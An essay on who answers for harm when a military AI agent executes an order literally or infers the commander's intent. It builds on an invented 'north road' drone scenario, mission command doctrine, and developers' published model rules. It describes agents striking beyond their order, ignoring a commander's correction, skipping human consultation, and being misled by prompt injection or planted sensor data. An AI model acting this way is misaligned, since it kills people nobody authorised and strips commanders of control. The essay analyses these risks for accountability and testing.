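# Who is responsible when a military AI agent interprets an order instead of executing it literally

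## Orders, intent and the question of who answers

A military AI agent is a software system that carries out a commander's task with some independence. It gathers information, chooses the steps and acts through whatever sensors, networks or weapons it has access to. Newer ones are often language-model agents, which are large language models joined to tools, memory and a control loop, and can plan and act on instructions in plain language. Plain language leaves room for interpretation. Designers can build an agent that does exactly what an order says, or one that acts on what it infers the commander wanted. If the agent then kills people whom nobody meant to kill, its design affects who has to answer for the deaths. That could be the commander who gave the order, the people who built or approved the agent, or possibly no one.

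Armed forces are moving towards such agents in stages. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Network, a programme the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, but a human will still choose among them. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants to go further and organise agents as subordinates under commanders. As a hobby, he runs dozens of agents at home that search for underpriced computer hardware and keep working within his stated intent when he is out of reach. The phrase "within his intent" comes from an older practice that armies developed for human subordinates.

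### What an order leaves to the subordinate

The U.S. Army's manual on directing forces, *Mission Command* (2019), defines an order as any spoken, written or signalled communication that carries instructions from a superior to a subordinate. The standard form has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Commanders use orders to assign tasks, allocate resources and delegate authority. But commanders write orders in advance, often far from where the orders will be carried out, and some of their assumptions will turn out to be false.

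Commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, is the usual way to let subordinates act sensibly when an order's details no longer fit. American commanders write it themselves, in a paragraph short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Australian doctrine also includes the method, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). Even close allies therefore differ on how much the statement should fix in advance. The statement also sets the limits within which subordinates may take the initiative.

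Armies that rely on intent in this way practise mission command, in which the superior says what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. It goes back to the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. The reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and the German army wrote the resulting method, *Auftragstaktik*, into its drill regulations in 1888. American officers had worked in a similar way without the name. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman in a letter to break up the Confederate army facing him and push into the enemy's interior. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it as early as possible. Sherman replied six days later with his plan and his understanding of what Grant wanted.

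NATO made mission command its overarching command philosophy in 2022, but *Multinational Mission Command* (2025), a study based on 33 interviews with senior NATO leaders, found that practice lagged behind doctrine. Mission command is usually contrasted with Russian "detailed command", in which the centre directs closely and juniors carry out instructions.

Under mission command, a subordinate follows an order until it no longer suits the situation and then has a duty to adapt, so carrying out an outdated order to the letter can be a failure of duty. The U.S. Army requires this initiative. If there is time, the subordinate reports the new situation and recommends a course of action. If the commander is out of contact, or an opportunity is about to vanish, the subordinate must depart from the order. An officer unsure whether to ask or to act should act, provided the action stays within the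 commander's intent. The officer should also consider whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action furthers what the higher commander wants. Under the American field regulations of 1941, inaction was to be censured more severely than an error of judgement.

The law of war and the rules of engagement limit that discretion, and they bind every soldier whatever the commander's intent. Commanders also tighten control when many units have to move together, as in the landing phase of an air assault.

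### Two ways to build the agent

An agent designed for literal execution does only what the words of an order specify, and stops or asks when those words don't cover the situation. An agent designed for intent inference estimates what the order-giver wants and acts on that estimate, even when it goes beyond or against the order's words. The two designs differ in who holds interpretive discretion, the power to settle what an order requires where its words leave that open. Literal execution keeps as much of this discretion as possible with the commander, while intent inference gives much of it to the machine.

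These designs are the ends of a range, and no workable agent is completely literal. An agent ordered to stop vehicles still has to classify an object as a vehicle and estimate whose it is, and it can make further errors in other steps of reading the order. Among the many designs in between, one agent might use its estimate of the order's purpose only to hold back, never to strike anything the order did not name. Another might draw up a wider plan and wait for the commander's approval. Human command varies in the same way. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats centralised and decentralised command as ends of a spectrum, along which commanders should move as the mission demands.

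Richard and colleagues describe an imagined agent that coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. It may do so because new intelligence has come in, as its users want, or because it has misread the commander's intent. Either way, each change of priorities sets off new taskings further down. The new list looks the same in both cases, so a commander who sees only that list cannot tell a sound adaptation from a mistake about his wishes, and this bears directly on who answers for the result.

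### The north road

Hepworth and colleagues think it would be hard to point to a fully autonomous weapon system that anyone has successfully deployed, so the following case is invented.

A commander sends a one-line order to an agent that controls armed drones: "stop enemy vehicles using the north road until 0600". The order gives no reason. At 0300 a column of enemy army trucks comes down the road, now carrying civilians fleeing the fighting.

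A literal agent destroys the trucks and kills the people in them. The trucks are enemy vehicles on the north road, and it is not yet six o'clock. The order's wording fully covers the case, so the agent does not stop to ask, even though following the order literally produces a bad result.

An intent-inferring agent with the same sensors detects the civilians and holds its fire. It then concludes that the order is meant to delay enemy reinforcements, and that they could bypass the road on a track through a nearby village. It strikes the track, which was not in the order, and kills residents.

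The act that kills the passengers fits the order's words but very probably defeats the commander's wishes. The strike on the track, which kills the residents, does not fit the order's words, and it is harder to judge whether it fits his wishes. He may have wanted to delay reinforcements, but he may equally have wanted the road empty for his own convoy at dawn, in which case the strike served none of his purposes.

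The case raises the question of who answers for the passengers and who for the residents. It doesn't show which design kills fewer people, since a different column on a different night could reverse the result.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

Military writing uses the word "responsibility" loosely. Under a U.S. Army manual, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and they remain "solely responsible and accountable" for what their subordinates do. But the same manual gives subordinates both responsibility and authority for fulfilling the commander's intent, and Hepworth and colleagues describe mission command as a system that delegates responsibility by design. These statements are consistent only if "responsibility" has more than one meaning.

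In the weakest sense, being responsible for a harm means having caused it, as a storm can be responsible for a shipwreck. The agent, the order and the work of the engineers who wrote the software are all causes of the deaths on the north road, so identifying causes does little to settle who should answer for them.

Blameworthiness requires more. A blameworthy person is a fair target for resentment or censure, and most accounts tie this to knowledge and control. Andreas Matthias, a researcher at the University of Kassel, adopted a version from earlier philosophers in which the person must know the particular facts surrounding the act and be able to choose freely among alternatives. At 0300 the commander does not know who is in the trucks. Someone might still blame him for an earlier act, such as sending an order that would run for hours with no instruction to check who was on the road, but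 that blame may be lighter than blame for the killing.

A person is accountable for a harm when others can rightly demand that they explain it. Someone can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong, as a ship's captain does after a collision that was the other vessel's fault. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account when something goes wrong, and that the more complex the system, the harder it is to say who is responsible. Mission command depends on this kind of accountability, since a subordinate who departs from an order reports to the commander and explains why. An AI agent can produce a log and even a fluent statement of reasons. Investigators would find both useful but would still want a person to appear before them and explain what happened.

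Finally, to be legally liable is to face consequences that a court or another authority can impose. Criminal punishment generally requires some fault in the accused, but compensation often does not. A state might therefore pay the families in the village even though no court could convict anyone.

If a human lieutenant had struck the village track on his own reading of the order, at least two people would have to account for it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes the American strategist John Boyd, who compared the German form of mission command to a contract: the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent, and the superior agrees to leave him wide freedom in how he does it. A lieutenant who abuses that freedom can lose his command or go to prison. The same article points out that a court can convict and punish a fallible commander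 but not a fallible robot. Nichols argues similarly, on practical grounds, that answerability follows when a superior orders a person into a position but not when he orders an agent into one, so the commander must own every authority and every risk.

His conclusion settles who ought to take on the burden, but it does not show that a commander who takes it on is to blame for what the agent did, or that a court would convict him.

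### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for the actions of some machines. He started from ordinary machines, where the operator is responsible for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and can therefore control it. For example, someone who burns down his house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

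Matthias then considered machines that learn. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss as an accident. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, using its own record of which terrain was easy to cross, and falls into a hole. The operator gave no steering command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted partly on data it collected after landing. Matthias held that, for a growing class of machine actions, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no human meets the conditions for being held responsible. It differs from bad luck because it seems that someone should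 answer for it.

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. However, there can be a gap in one sense of responsibility without a gap in another. For example, the state may compensate the villagers and the commander may give a full account to an inquiry, even though nobody is blameworthy for the strike.

His examples also differ from the north road case because they are machines that change their own rules in use. An agent that infers intent can surprise its commander without learning anything, if an order leaves its purpose unstated. His remarks on the operating manual apply more easily. An order that an agent executes to the letter resembles a manual, because the commander can tell from it beforehand roughly what the machine will do. The commander cannot do this with a purpose that the agent has inferred for itself.

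Campaigners, lawyers and diplomats have tried to prevent gaps in responsibility by demanding meaningful human control, which means enough human control over the use of force for humans to remain responsible for it. Participants in UN talks now refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

In one version of the story, the commander on the north road did not know who was in the trucks, a fact about the targets his order described. In the other, he did not know how the agent would interpret his order, so he did not foresee that it would strike the village track. Whether either kind of ignorance excuses him, and to what degree, depends on how much of the interpretation he had left to the agent.

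## How interpretation passes from the commander to the machine

Until a few years ago, a commander could hardly leave a machine to interpret an order, because machines could not take orders in ordinary language. Engineers had to foresee each goal and program it before deployment. A surveillance system could raise an alert when something crossed a perimeter, but an officer could not tell it halfway through an operation to prioritize finding a hostage. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how large language models have changed this. An officer can now tell an agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and ask which one. Without being programmed for that search beforehand, the agent can go through all the sensor data, find that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and give a probable answer with its reasoning.

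### Announced plans and fielded systems

The US Department of War wants to command much more than cameras this way. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, the department promises AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A few days later the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for bringing in commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for orchestrators, programs that turn one instruction into tasks for many autonomous vehicles. The unit wants people to direct these programs "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. The north road order contains an effect and a time limit but no constraints or priorities.

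The strategy and the prize are plans, but other systems already exist. Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American defence company Anduril, merges data from thousands of sensors, recommends actions and can pass a commander's decisions on to drones and weapons. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that a language model runs it. Language models are used in real operations for analysis. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) cites reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helps to analyse intelligence and rank potential targets in the US military's Maven Smart System. Neither example is a language-model agent that carries a one-line order through to a strike, as the invented agent on the north road does.

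### Reading the words

In a language-model agent, the model works in a loop. It receives the order and any other information the agent has collected, proposes a step, calls a tool such as a camera or a drone, and receives the result. It repeats this cycle until the goal appears to be met.

Three parties shape this loop's output. The commander writes the order. An integrator, which may be a company or a military unit, builds the agent and chooses its tools, memory, information sources and standing instructions. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains the underlying model. Their relative influence changes as the agent works through the order.

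The order's wording already leaves a lot open. To "stop" a vehicle could mean to destroy it, disable it, block its way or turn it back. "Until 0600" could refer to when the operation ends or how long to hold each vehicle. A truck parked on the verge may or may not be "using" the road.

Under literal execution, the integrator decides what the words of an order will mean before anyone issues it, and records the meanings in something like a dictionary. "Stop" might mean "destroy", and "enemy vehicle" might mean any object that the image-recognition software labels as one with at least 95% confidence. This is also interpretation, but the commander can look up what "stop" will do before giving the order and choose a different word.

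An agent built for intent inference has no such dictionary. Its model picks the meaning that seems most likely in context, which depends on the text the developer used in training. The developer therefore has some influence on whether the agent interprets "stop" as an order to set up a roadblock or to fire a missile, even though nobody at the developer considered this particular road.

### Filling in what the order omits

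The order also leaves out its purpose. Staff officers deal with gaps like this in mission analysis. They identify the specified tasks, which the order states, and the implied tasks, which it does not state but the unit must carry out to succeed.

Park and colleagues, who work in defence research and at a university in South Korea, propose that a language model identify implied tasks from the text of an order. In their example, the order tells a unit to secure an objective, and the system adds the implied task of securing a route so that troops can seize the objective. In the doctrine they describe, commanders identify implied tasks by their own judgement, so the proposal moves part of the commander's thinking into the model. The commander would still choose among the finished plans. They want the phase that identifies tasks to be the most precise, since a mistake in it is likely to produce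 flawed plans later.

Their system reads orders in the standard five-paragraph format, which states the superior's intent in writing. A one-line order contains no such statement, so an agent that infers intent has to look for the purpose elsewhere, perhaps in last week's orders or in the general pattern that armies close roads at night to delay reinforcements. The commander influences this step mostly through what he leaves out of the order, and the integrator through the choice of documents the agent can search. If the plan for the dawn convoy sits in a database that the agent cannot open, the agent is unlikely to account for the possibility that the commander wants the road clear for his own trucks.

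When an order does not state its purpose, a literal agent does not infer one. It can act without one because the integrator has limited it to acts that the order names, so it cannot add the village track to its targets because of a theory about reinforcements.

### Splitting the goal

A purpose such as "delay the reinforcements" is too general to specify where a drone should fly, so the agent breaks it into sub-goals. Davidovic imagines an agent directed to maintain air superiority over a sector. It generates sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, and reorders them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for a human to rewrite the list.

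On the north road, the agent might derive four sub-goals: watch the road, identify what comes down it, find routes around the road, and close those routes. The third sub-goal brings the village into the operation. Each sub-goal follows plausibly from the one before, and none looks like a decision to attack somewhere new. A literal agent would follow only the steps the integrator wrote, such as detect, classify, strike and report, and could not add its own.

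Larger agents give sub-goals to subagents, which are copies of the agent or other programs that each do part of the job. Richard and colleagues point out that engineers normally fix the interface between two components during design, when testers can examine it. The interface between two agents, however, is text that one generates during the operation and the other interprets. A subagent told to "close the bypass" may never receive the commander's order.

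They also imagine separate subagents that plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for one operation. Each plan is sound by itself, but the three are based on different positions and timings for the same forces, and the conflict appears only when the orchestrator combines them. Staff officers used to check for this as they talked to one another. By this stage little of the commander's wording may be left, so it matters a great deal whether the integrator set up the system to pass the original order to every subagent.

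### Re-ranking as memory and context change

The agent reprioritises its sub-goals as information comes in. Suppose that at 2300 it saw a single army truck turn onto the village track and stored the note "enemy uses track as bypass". At 0300 its cameras show civilians in the column on the road. The agent lowers the priority of striking the road and makes closing the track, which the note supports, its top priority. An identical agent that started work at midnight would not have the note and might only have held its fire.

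Memory also mixes up what an agent saw with what it concluded. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships. The officer who takes the next watch inherits the system's inferences and observations, with nothing to distinguish them. Similarly, an officer who came on duty at 0200 on the north road would find the enemy's bypass on the map as if it were an established fact. He could correct it only if he suspected it was wrong.

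An integrator can avoid much of this in a literal design by clearing the memory with each new order and fixing the priorities, but a person then has to rewrite the order whenever the situation changes.

Some of the variation comes from no human decision except, at most, the decision to accept a system whose outputs vary. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, and in an agent each output feeds into the next step, so small differences can grow. Two staffs that give the same problem to the same planning system may receive different plans, as Richard and colleagues note, even if neither staff made an error.

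### Deciding whether to ask

The agent could stop at any point and consult the commander. In a literal design, the integrator specifies when it must do so. The agent might have to ask when its confidence in identifying a vehicle falls below 95%, or when the order does not mention the kind of object in front of it. Neither trigger would fire at 0300 on the north road.

An AI agent designed to infer a commander's intent judges when to ask a human, and it may also find a way to avoid asking. Davidovic describes an agent that recalls how the shade of trees once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle. When a similar vehicle appears under trees, the agent may proceed with less confidence than usual or send another sensor to look, in either case without telling a human.

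Programmers can write explicit rules for when to consult a human, but a language model still has to interpret those rules. For example, the rule "ask before any action outside the order" protects the village only if the model classes closing the track as outside the order. If the model concludes that the order includes closing the track, the rule gives it no reason to ask. The more confident it is in a wrong interpretation, the less likely the commander is to hear of it. A read-back, in which the agent restates the order before acting, would show the commander its interpretation whether or not it had doubts.

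Research on civilian agents gives some reason to worry about how they handle unclear or changing goals. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which users changed their goals mid-conversation, and agents with high overall success could still recover poorly or adapt slowly. They also cite work in which many leading models broke constraints when researchers pressured them to achieve an outcome. They caution that such findings remain untested in command and control, and that testers still lack a standard way to tell a sensible adaptation from the pursuit of a misread goal.

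Officers who receive constant requests for approval get used to granting them, and once they approve nearly everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision.

### When the enemy supplies the context

An enemy who can reach the agent's sensors, documents or messages can also influence how it interprets an order. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, uses the term "interpretive divergence" for cases where an agent's understanding of a command departs from what the operator meant. An adversary can cause this without altering the commander's order, through planted intelligence, false sensor signals or indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read.

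In the north road example, the enemy might broadcast fake radio traffic about tanks gathering in the village. An agent that already treats its purpose as delaying reinforcements would then have an apparently strong reason to strike there. False data can also fool a literal agent, for instance by making a bus look like an army truck, but it can mislead that agent only about what is on the road, not about whether the commander also wants the village track closed.

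Hidden instructions are hard to filter out because a language model can treat the same text as information or as a command. Software can check that an incoming report has the right format and plausible values, but Richard and colleagues warn that a report can pass these checks and still redirect the agent.

A commander who notices the deception may also find it hard to undo. Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. After 23 minutes, false sensor data suggests a valuable target nearby, and three drones turn their sensors to it. Five minutes later, the commander tells the drones to disregard it. Two of the three comply. The third, which has gathered the most evidence from the false source, acknowledges the instruction but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target.

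### Developers' rules for reading instructions

Developers partly shape how a model interprets instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. Claude should look for the most plausible reading, avoid assuming too much about what people "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

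One example in Claude's constitution resembles the problem on the north road. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. An agent that treated the village track this way would report it to the commander and leave it alone. The constitution also says that when a business gives an instruction without a reason, Claude should usually assume there is a legitimate one, as a new employee would, but give less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do. Claude should treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not commands, which offers some protection against prompt injection.

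OpenAI calls its equivalent document the Model Spec and published a new version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because models that take more consequential actions need to understand human intentions, so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI therefore intends memory to influence how a model interprets an order.

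An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) required a model to consider the purpose behind an instruction as well as its wording, but barred it from pursuing goals by any means that its instructions neither spelled out nor logically required. It could advise a user on a quarrel with a colleague, for instance, but could not message the colleague on its own initiative.

For longer tasks, OpenAI required the model and the user to agree on a scope that covered which sub-goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause. The scope had to include a time limit, and it also applied to any subagents. The model could not go beyond it even when doing so seemed to be in the user's interest. If the user's goals were unclear, the model was to minimize irreversible harm.

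In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new Spec similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases.

The 2025 rules would have allowed an agent on the north road to hold its fire based on its estimate of the commander's purpose. Striking the track would very probably have broken those rules, since the order neither mentioned the track nor logically required closing it. Anthropic's example of the extra bugs suggests the same limit. Both companies want a model to infer intent generously when interpreting a request, but to be much more careful about adding to it. Their published rules therefore fall somewhere between the two designs.

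Published rules describe a model's intended behavior, which its actual behavior may not match. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can never cover every situation.

It is uncertain how far this applies to military versions. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for Anthropic's mainline, general-access models and acknowledge that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI applied a set of "red-line" principles to all deployments, including a ban on using its models to facilitate war crimes. Such principles limit what people may use a model for, not how the model reads an ambiguous order. In March, OpenAI (2026) described an agreement to deploy its systems in the Pentagon's classified environments and named three red lines that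 guide its work with the department. An integrator would do better to test whether a model supplied on such terms reads orders as the public version reads requests than to assume that it does.

### Scoring the misreadings

Sahoo proposes a test for this purpose. Before deployment, operators write a set of typical instructions and record what they mean by each. A red team, whose job is to play the enemy, surrounds the instructions with misleading context. Testers then compare the agent's reading of each instruction with the recorded meaning and express the difference as a distance *d*, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch. For *N* instructions, the Interpretive Alignment Score is one minus the average distance:

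Score = 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *N*

Suppose five orders produce distances of 0, 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.05. The average is 0.15, so the score is 0.85. The dashboard that Sahoo designed for commanders raises an alert only when this score falls below 0.7, so it would raise none here, even though the agent badly misread the fourth order, which would score just 0.4 by itself. If that order sent drones to a village, the agent's accurate readings of the other four would not protect the people who live there.

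Larger tests do not solve the problem. An agent that completely misread 30 of 100 orders and read the other 70 perfectly would score exactly 0.7, which would still not trigger an alert.

The same framework combines the alignment score with five other measures of control, such as how well the agent responds to corrections. It takes the lowest of the six as the overall result, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. Testers could apply this principle to individual orders by reporting the worst reading next to the average.

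Testers would also need to decide carefully what counts as a large distance between two interpretations. "Delay the reinforcements" and "keep the road empty for our convoy" both explain the north road order, and on most nights they would lead to the same actions. But only the first gives the agent any reason to strike the track, so testers who care about the village should treat the distance between them as large.

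In this scheme, the procurement agency sets the minimum score for deployment, so its officials help decide how much misreading a commander must tolerate. The test depends on operators writing down what they mean by each order, which the commander on the north road did not do.

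## The case that literal execution keeps the order-giver accountable

When a commander writes down exactly what he wants and a machine does exactly that, there seems to be little doubt that he should answer for the result. People already think this way about simpler weapons. They don't blame an artillery shell for where it lands, and Sahoo notes that a drone flying between programmed waypoints "cannot misinterpret an instruction". The case for literal execution is that the same reasoning applies to AI agents.

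### The instrument argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A commander who gives an order decides what is to be done, and the words of the order record that decision.
2. A literal agent does only what those words specify, and stops or asks where they run out, so it adds no decision of its own.
3. Something that carries out a person's decision without adding to it is that person's instrument, and what the instrument does is that person's act.
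4. People answer for their own acts.

It follows that the commander answers for everything the agent does within his order. On this view he destroyed the trucks on the north road himself, however far away he was and however long after his order the agent struck. In the same way, a farmer who wires a shotgun to his barn door shoots the person who opens it, even if he is asleep at the time and never learns who it was.

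Under this argument, someone also seems to be responsible for every harm. If the agent stays within the order, the commander is responsible. If it strikes the village track, which the order did not mention, it has malfunctioned, and the people who built it are responsible, like the maker of Matthias's exploding candle. An inquiry can tell the two cases apart by comparing what the agent did with the wording of the order, which was set before the strike. The commander cannot excuse himself by saying that the machine misunderstood him. Having to spell out what he wants may also make him more careful about what he asks for, as some experiments on delegation suggest.

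### Deciding in advance

The north road order is one line long, so it records little about anyone's decision. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, describes a much fuller record in her chapter on "advance control directives". She starts with autonomous systems that are hard for people to monitor. Some, such as cyber defences, act faster than anyone can follow. Others, such as a vessel crossing deep ocean at a few knots, do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. Devitt asks whether people could think decisions through beforehand, without time pressure, and sign a document that governs the machine later.

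Devitt's model is the advance care directive, which emerged in the 1970s as a way for patients to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life. The patient decides now what others should do later, when he can no longer decide for himself. The decision remains his, even if it may lead to his death. Devitt quotes an article by Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie as legal support for a military version. They argue that a device can be distant in both space and time from the person responsible for it and "still be under command", provided that an identifiable person directs it and is accountable for what it does.

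To prepare a directive, a commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow fast systems down and speed slow ones up until a person could follow the decisions. The directive would set out which missions the system may carry out, in what conditions, under which laws, and what records it must keep. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. Once out of contact, the system would compare its situation with the scenarios in the directive and act on the instructions for the one that fits. Devitt argues that if a use of autonomous weapons is justified at all, it ought to have a directive of this kind, though she does not promote any particular use.

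Devitt's proposal requires more of both the commander and the machine than pure literalism does. A literal agent needs only an order and a way to look up what its words mean. Under a directive, the system has to work out which scenario it is in and which of the authorised means is most likely to succeed. The directive also states the commander's goals, risk preferences and values, and a machine cannot follow all of these to the letter. It can obey "do not fire within 200 metres of a building" literally, but "accept delay rather than endanger civilians" requires some standard for how much delay and how much danger are acceptable. Either the planners convert such statements into numbers beforehand or the machine interprets them. Devitt expects directives to be more analytical than orders to human subordinates, with the parameters worked out in simulation, which suggests that she prefers the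 numbers.

Planners who ran the north road order through a simulator might well have asked what the agent should do if the trucks were carrying civilians. If they had not, the directive would have protected the passengers no better than the one-line order did. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence from medicine that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and few planning conversations are detailed enough to cover what eventually happens. She replies that designers can limit a machine to functions for which planning works, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind.

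The two kinds of directive also differ morally, because a patient consents to the treatment of his own body, while the people in the trucks have not consented to anything. The medical model supports the claim that the instrument argument needs, that a decision can remain someone's own long after he made it, but it does not give the commander permission to put other people at risk.

### Whose reading of "enemy vehicle"?

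The instrument argument assumes that words can specify what an agent is to do. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule forbidding vehicles in the park to show where this assumption fails. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, where somebody has to choose whether the rule applies.

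A human park keeper makes that choice when the child with the toy car reaches the gate. For a literal agent, the people who chose the training images and thresholds for its image-recognition software made it months earlier. They decided, perhaps without noticing, whether an "enemy vehicle" includes an army ambulance or a farmer's lorry with a soldier at the wheel. They have therefore added something to the commander's decision, even though the agent itself may add nothing. A high confidence score doesn't establish what the object is either. As Devitt points out, 95% confidence that an object is a truck measures how well it fits the model, and an enemy might achieve that score with cardboard wheels.

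A defender of the argument can reply that the commander adopts the programmer's definitions by using the words. All orders rely on meanings that other people have fixed, and an officer who orders fire on a grid reference did not draw the map. If the commander can look up what "enemy vehicle" covers and has time to choose a different term, he is responsible for what it means. If he can't, the programmer and whoever approved the definitions share the responsibility with him, and an inquiry can find them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Hart's example leaves nobody responsible, but it gives up the claim that the order-giver alone is responsible. It also works much better for a written list of definitions than for a neural network trained on a million images, because no commander can usefully look up what the network counts as an enemy vehicle.

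Hart later raised a difficulty closer to the north road case. People who make rules cannot foresee every situation, and until an unexpected one arises, they have not decided what they want done about it. The trucks are well within the core meaning of "enemy vehicles", but the commander had never weighed stopping a column against the lives of civilians travelling in it. Hart's critic Lon Fuller made a related point when he asked whether the park rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but people still have to know what the rule is for before they can answer.

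If Hart and Fuller are right, the order records a decision about vehicles in general but not about these ones. The best answer is that anyone who gives a general order accepts that it will apply to cases he did not imagine. A commander who orders an agent to stop all enemy vehicles could have added an exception or a shorter time limit.

### Careless orders and unlucky ones

Even if the strike on the trucks was the commander's act, he may not be to blame for it, because he did not know who was in them and a literal agent would not have told him. But Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad and cooked apples*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only from people who did not keep themselves from being informed.

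The natural reply is to blame the commander for the order. Devitt counts an action as reckless if the person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and as negligent if the person fails to consider probable harm. If a patrol had told the commander that afternoon that the enemy was moving families out on army trucks, sending the order anyway would have been reckless. If he had no such report but knew that people were leaving the nearby town by any transport available, failing to consider who might be on the road would have been negligent.

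The agent's literal design strengthens this reply. The farmer with the shotgun cannot excuse himself by saying he did not expect his neighbour, because he knew the gun would fire at anyone. Similarly, the commander knew the agent would make only the exceptions he had written. He could have expected a human lieutenant, but not the agent, to phone him about the passengers, so he had more reason to think about them himself.

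But in a third version of the facts, no report mentioned civilians, the enemy had never carried any, and a careful officer with a good staff would have sent the same order. The commander caused the deaths and owes an explanation, but it is hard to see what he did wrong. Literal execution can therefore result in harm that nobody is to blame for. Whether to call this a responsibility gap or terrible luck depends on whether somebody else, such as the integrator, should have foreseen it. Criminal courts have their own rules on when a person is liable for what they ordered.

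### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

The instrument argument could encourage this, since it always directs attention to the order-giver. The commander on the north road might be a junior officer who has used the agent for a week. A contractor wrote the agent's definitions, a procurement office accepted them, and her superior told her to close the road by midnight, but her name is on the order. Devitt calls such people "cooked apples", good soldiers whom an institution has put where they cannot exercise proper judgement. She expects society to punish them out of a desire for accountability,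 while the people who create and maintain the systems face little of it.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, offers some support for her prediction. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Investigators criticised the ship's touch-screen steering system, which crews found so unreliable that they regularly disabled the screen. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the organisations and officials behind the software accountable. The captain was partly at fault, because he had switched the system to a backup mode without some of its safeguards, but his ship's officers were only one part of a long chain of decisions. Official investigations can also focus too narrowly on the captain. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Defense Department's report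 referred to the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages, and never to the company that developed the ship's combat system.

Defenders of literal execution can say that this is a fault in how institutions assign blame, and that their design helps to correct it. If the definitions and the order are both on file, the junior officer can show that she did not write the line in question. Devitt's directive would divide responsibility between manufacturer and commander before anything went wrong. The commander also chose the words, and may have had hours to do so, unlike Elish's typical operator, who inherits a failing system with seconds to act. How well this defence works depends on whether investigators look beyond the officer, and on whether she had the time and knowledge to use the choice the argument assumes she had.

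### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

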